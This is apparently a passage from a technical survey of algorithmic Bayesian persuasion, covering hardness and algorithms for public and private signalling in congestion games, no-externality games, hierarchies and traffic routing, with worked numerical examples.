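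For public signals, Zhou and colleagues assume that players choose the pure equilibrium that is best for the principal. They group the equilibria by how many players use each resource and, for each ordered pair of resources r and r′, by whether a player on r would gain by moving to r′. In the example this gives at most 231 × 2⁶ = 14,784 groups, compared with about 3.5 billion action profiles. For each group, a matching algorithm checks whether the players' lists allow such an equilibrium, and a linear program finds the best belief.

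These linear programs work even if the state changes how steeply costs rise. Each group fixes the number of players on every resource, so the belief multiplies only known costs.

With many resources, public signalling becomes hard even if all players have the same list of resources. The state is a point in a network, and each point is also a resource. The resource that matches the state costs 1 − 1/n² if n players use it. Resources linked to the state cost 3, all others cost 1, and a backup resource always costs 1. Suppose the principal can divide almost all the points into a few equal groups, each containing N unlinked points. The principal announces the group that contains the state, and the N players spread out over its N points. The player alone on the matching resource has cost 0 and the others have cost 1 each, so the total cost is N − 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that distinguishing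 networks that can be divided this way from others in which every scheme costs at least N − 31/40 is NP-hard, which rules out an FPTAS.

The hardness result does not depend on equilibrium selection. Getting within a factor 1 + 1/(5N) of the optimum remains NP-hard even if we judge the algorithm's scheme by its best equilibrium and the optimal scheme by its worst.

It is not yet known whether private signalling is hard with many resources. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it is, even with one state and identical lists. As evidence, they prove that finding a violated constraint in the dual program is NP-hard. This does not prove the conjecture, because the equivalence between finding violated constraints and optimising applies to algorithms that handle every linear objective, and here only one objective matters.

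### Deciding before the message arrives

*Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) weakens the obedience condition. Players decide whether to follow the principal's advice before they receive it, as drivers do when they choose whether to rely on a navigation app, so each player compares following every recommendation with taking the best fixed route.

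The difference can be large. Suppose one of two main roads is clear and the other has a ten-minute delay, with either equally likely to be the clear one, and a side road always has a six-minute delay. The city wants a driver to take the side road. A driver who decides after each message will never do so, since at any belief one of the main roads has an expected delay of at most five minutes. A driver who decides in advance whether to follow the app expects a five-minute delay without it. The city can therefore recommend the side road five times out of six and the clear main road otherwise, because following this advice also means an average delay of five minutes.

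Castiglioni and colleagues allow any network and any number of players, with affine costs that depend on the state. If all players share an origin and a destination, their algorithm finds the best scheme in polynomial time. It uses the dual program, which has few variables and one constraint for each state and action profile. Because the players are interchangeable, the algorithm can find the most violated constraint by choosing only how many players use each road. Affine costs make the quantity to minimise convex in these numbers. The algorithm therefore replaces each road with n copies, where n is the number of players. Each copy has room for one player and costs at least as much as the one before. The problem is then to find a minimum-cost flow of n players through the new network, which a standard algorithm does quickly.

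If the players have different options, finding the best scheme is NP-hard, even when there is only one state and each player chooses a single resource with an affine cost. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in the players' options, and the number of resources grows with the number of variables.

| When players decide | Game | Finding the best private scheme |
|---|---|---|
| After the message | One resource each, individual lists, fixed number of resources | Polynomial time |
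| After the message | One resource each, identical lists, many resources | Open, conjectured NP-hard |
| Before the message | Routes through a network, shared origin and destination, affine costs | Polynomial time |
| Before the message | One resource each, individual lists, many resources | NP-hard |

Individual lists cause no difficulty when there are few resources, because the algorithm can store a separate probability for every player and every division of the players. With many resources, there are too many divisions to list, and the only known fast algorithms rely on interchangeable players. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) already gave such an algorithm for one state and one resource per player. If the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues is true, then in symmetric games with affine costs, the best Nash equilibrium and the best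 scheme for players who decide in advance are easy to find, but the best scheme for players who decide afterwards is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues know of no other class of games with this pattern.

### Players who do not affect one another

Some of the difficulty remains even when the players do not interact. In a model by Arieli and Babichenko, each of n players chooses whether to act, for example by buying a product. Player i gains u_i(θ) by acting in state θ, whatever the others do. The principal's payoff f(S) depends on the set S of players who act. Ignoring ties, each belief determines this set, which takes the place of the support profile, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets.

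Suppose there are ten players and the product is good or bad with equal probability. A buyer gains 1 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, so a player will buy only if the product is good with probability at least 10/11. The principal earns 1 if at least one player buys. The principal always recommends buying when the product is good, so each player will follow the recommendation as long as they receive it at most one time in ten when the product is bad.

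| Signals when the product is bad | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Private: recommend buying to one random player | 1 |
| Private: recommend buying to each player independently with probability 1/10 | 0.83 |
| Public: recommend buying to everyone with probability 1/10 | 0.55 |

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, prove that the gap between private and public schemes can grow like a power of the number of players. For example, replace the bad state with ten bad states, with all eleven states equally likely. Let a buyer gain 1 in the good state and lose 1 in any other, and let the principal earn 1 when somebody buys in a bad state. With private signals, the principal can recommend buying to player j in bad state j, and to everyone in the good state. Each player who hears this advice is indifferent and so willing to buy, and the principal earns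 10/11. With public signals, all players hold the same belief, and nobody buys unless that belief gives the good state probability at least 1/2. The principal then earns at most 1/11.

Private schemes are often easy to compute too. Dughmi and Xu prove that when f never falls as more players act, finding the best private scheme is exactly as hard as maximising f(S) plus a sum of fixed weights for the members of S. If f depends only on the number of players who act, we can solve this by trying each number k and taking the k players with the highest weights. The problem is also easy if each extra player adds more to f when more others act.

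If additional participants instead bring diminishing returns, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best payoff. With two states, Dughmi and Xu reach this fraction by sending every player independent advice, as in the second row of the table. Their scheme does not depend on f, so the principal can use it without knowing how the players' choices combine.

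For public signals, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best scheme, even if the principal cares only about how many players act. The difference comes from the obedience conditions. Private signals require one condition per player, averaged over all the times the player hears "act", whereas public signals require a separate condition for each player and each set S, because everyone hears the entire announcement.

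A scheme within a constant factor of the optimum is easy to compute when players gain and lose equal amounts. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a person who guesses a string of bits after hearing from an AI system that wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. All the guesses depend on one belief, so this is a public signalling problem with one player per bit. In the paper's scheme, the AI system draws a second string from the prior and announces both strings without saying which is real. The person considers them equally likely and guesses 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. A bit that is 1 with probability p then produces a guess of 1 with probability 2p − p². No scheme can exceed the smaller of 2p and 1, so this scheme achieves at least three quarters of the optimum. Unless P = NP, the hard cases of Dughmi and Xu must therefore involve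 players whose gains and losses differ in size.

### Few states, or slightly disobedient players

The best public signalling scheme is also easy to compute when there are few states. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) shows this by counting the cells into which the players' indifference conditions divide the space of beliefs. With three states, the conditions of 20 players create at most 211 cells, so at most 211 of the 1,048,576 sets of players can occur as the group that acts. One linear program with a signal for each cell finds the best scheme.

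This works for any function f, even one that is hard to maximise directly. With private signals, the problem can be hard even for two states, because players can hold different beliefs, so the principal can bring about many more sets. Public signals give the principal less control, which here makes the best scheme easier to find.

Xu's result requires the players' payoffs to be non-degenerate, meaning that not too many players are indifferent at the same belief. If every player gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, all of them are indifferent at a belief of 1/2. The principal can then choose any of the 2ⁿ sets of players, so finding the best scheme includes maximising f. Tiny random changes to the payoffs remove such ties.

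With many states, Xu assumes that players follow advice that lowers their payoff by at most ε. If f has diminishing returns, does not depend on the state and never falls as more players act, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a scheme within a factor 1 − ε of the best. If f can fall, the guarantee drops to a fraction (1 − 2ε)/2 of the best payoff. The algorithm samples states, as in the section on general games, and relies on a proof that functions with diminishing returns are stable when each player's choice is wrong with small probability. Voting objectives need not have diminishing returns. For a voting game with two options, *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) used ETH to show that even this relaxed problem takes quasi-polynomial time. Because ETH has been refuted, the bound must now rely on SH and is slightly weaker, as it was for zero-sum games.

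Xu also considers players who decide in advance whether to follow public advice. With two actions, such a player compares following the advice with always acting and with never acting. These comparisons give the same inequalities as the private obedience conditions, so for these players a public announcement can achieve everything that private messages can. The best scheme is again easy to compute if and only if f minus a sum of weights is easy to maximise.

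### When some players see other players' messages

Many organisations lie between the private and public cases, because managers can read what their subordinates receive. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies a setting with two possible states, in which each player chooses whether to act and players do not affect one another. The hierarchy is a forest if each player has at most one direct superior.

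Zabarnyi's example has three players and a prior of 1/2. Player 1 acts if the good state has probability at least 1/2, while players 2 and 3 act if it is at least 2/3. The principal earns 1 if at least two players act.

| Who sees what | Best payoff |
|---|---|
| Each player sees only their own message | 1 |
| Player 1 also sees the messages to 2 and 3 | 5/6 |
| Player 1 sees everything, and player 2 also sees the message to 3 | 3/4 |

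With private messages, the principal tells player 1 nothing, encourages both of the others in the good state, and encourages one of them at random in the bad state. An encouraged player believes that the state is good with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so at least two players always act. If player 1 can see the other messages, a single encouragement under this scheme reveals that the state is bad, so the principal must sometimes encourage only one player in the good state as well. In the best scheme, the principal encourages only player 2, only player 3, or both in the good state, and only player 2, only player 3, or neither in the bad state, each with probability 1/3. After a single encouragement, player 1 considers the states equally likely and acts. At least two players therefore always act in the good state, and they do so with probability 2/3 in the bad state.

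If each participant is worth a fixed amount to the principal, the best scheme for any forest is easy to find, because only the distribution of each player's beliefs matters, not how different players' beliefs are correlated. In a forest, a set of such distributions is possible exactly when each averages to the prior and each superior's beliefs refine those of their subordinates, and both conditions are linear. Zabarnyi also gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the principal's payoff depends only on how many players act. The scheme may use exponentially many signals, so the algorithm returns a short description of it.

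A hierarchy makes the best private scheme harder to compute when each participant is worth more to the principal if others also take part. Without a hierarchy, the scheme is easy to compute, but Zabarnyi proves that there is no FPTAS for forests unless P = NP, even if every tree is a chain of three people. If players can have several superiors, there is no FPTAS even when the principal's payoff depends only on the number of participants and takes three values.

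### Reaching the best traffic flow

When the players are a continuum of drivers, the principal no longer has to track individuals. Koessler and colleagues show that the size of the program that finds the best private scheme then depends only on the numbers of actions and states. However, the program is no longer linear, because the flow on a road is now an unknown that multiplies the road's cost.

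Private advice achieved the planner's flow in the two-road example of Ambrogio and colleagues, but it cannot always do so. They prove a revelation principle for drivers and use it to find necessary and sufficient conditions for private advice to achieve that flow. The conditions apply to networks with affine travel times where the flow on each road determines the flow on each route.

We can work out the condition for two roads of slope 1 and one unit of traffic. Let t be the offset of the second road minus that of the first, and suppose t always lies between −2 and 2. The planner sends a share 1/2 + t/4 of drivers to the first road, which makes it faster than the second by t/2. Drivers sent to the first road obey if the average of (1/2 + t/4)·t/2 over the states is at least zero. Drivers sent to the second road obey if the average of (1/2 − t/4)·t/2 is at most zero. Both hold exactly when

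average of t² ≥ 2 × |average of t|.

In the original example, t is 0.6 or −1, so the left side is 0.68 and the right side is 0.4. If t were 0.6 or 0.2 instead, the left side would be 0.2 and the right side 0.8. The first road would then be faster in both states under the planner's flow, so drivers sent to the second road would have no reason to take it. Private advice can reach the best flow only if the state is uncertain enough for the advice to help drivers.

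### Schemes that work in every equilibrium

The revelation principle guarantees that obeying the principal is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two options. Staying out pays 1, and joining a platform pays the smaller of 4y and 4 − 4y, where y is the share of players who join. In every equilibrium without signals, the average payoff is 1, and public signals cannot change that.

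Private advice can raise the average payoff to 4/3. With probability 1/3, the principal tells everyone to stay out, and otherwise tells a random half to join. Those who join earn 2. A player told to stay out considers the two cases equally likely, because the second case is twice as likely to occur but only half of the players receive this advice in it. Joining would pay 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 1, which is the same as the payoff from staying out. But it is also an equilibrium for all players to ignore the advice and stay out, because joining pays nothing when everyone else stays out. The improvement therefore depends on optimistic selection.

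This cannot happen if the game has a strictly concave potential in every state. Such a potential is the counterpart, for payoffs, of the strictly convex function that traffic equilibria minimise. Koessler and colleagues prove that every information structure then has a unique equilibrium outcome. Parallel roads whose travel times strictly increase with traffic satisfy the condition. On a general network, where a route combines several roads, the potential may be only weakly concave. The flows can then differ between equilibria, but for every outcome that private advice can produce, some scheme gives the same expected total payoff in all of its equilibria.

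The principal can use simple messages. In the two-road example, the service divides the drivers into 20 equal groups and sends 13 randomly chosen groups to the first road when the second is slow, and 5 when the second is clear. These shares, 65 and 25 per cent, produce the best flow, and no other equilibrium exists. When the shares are irrational, groups of equal size can only approximate them. In games with finitely many players, schemes that work in every equilibrium usually need much more complicated messages, and often infinitely many of them, even if each player has only two actions.
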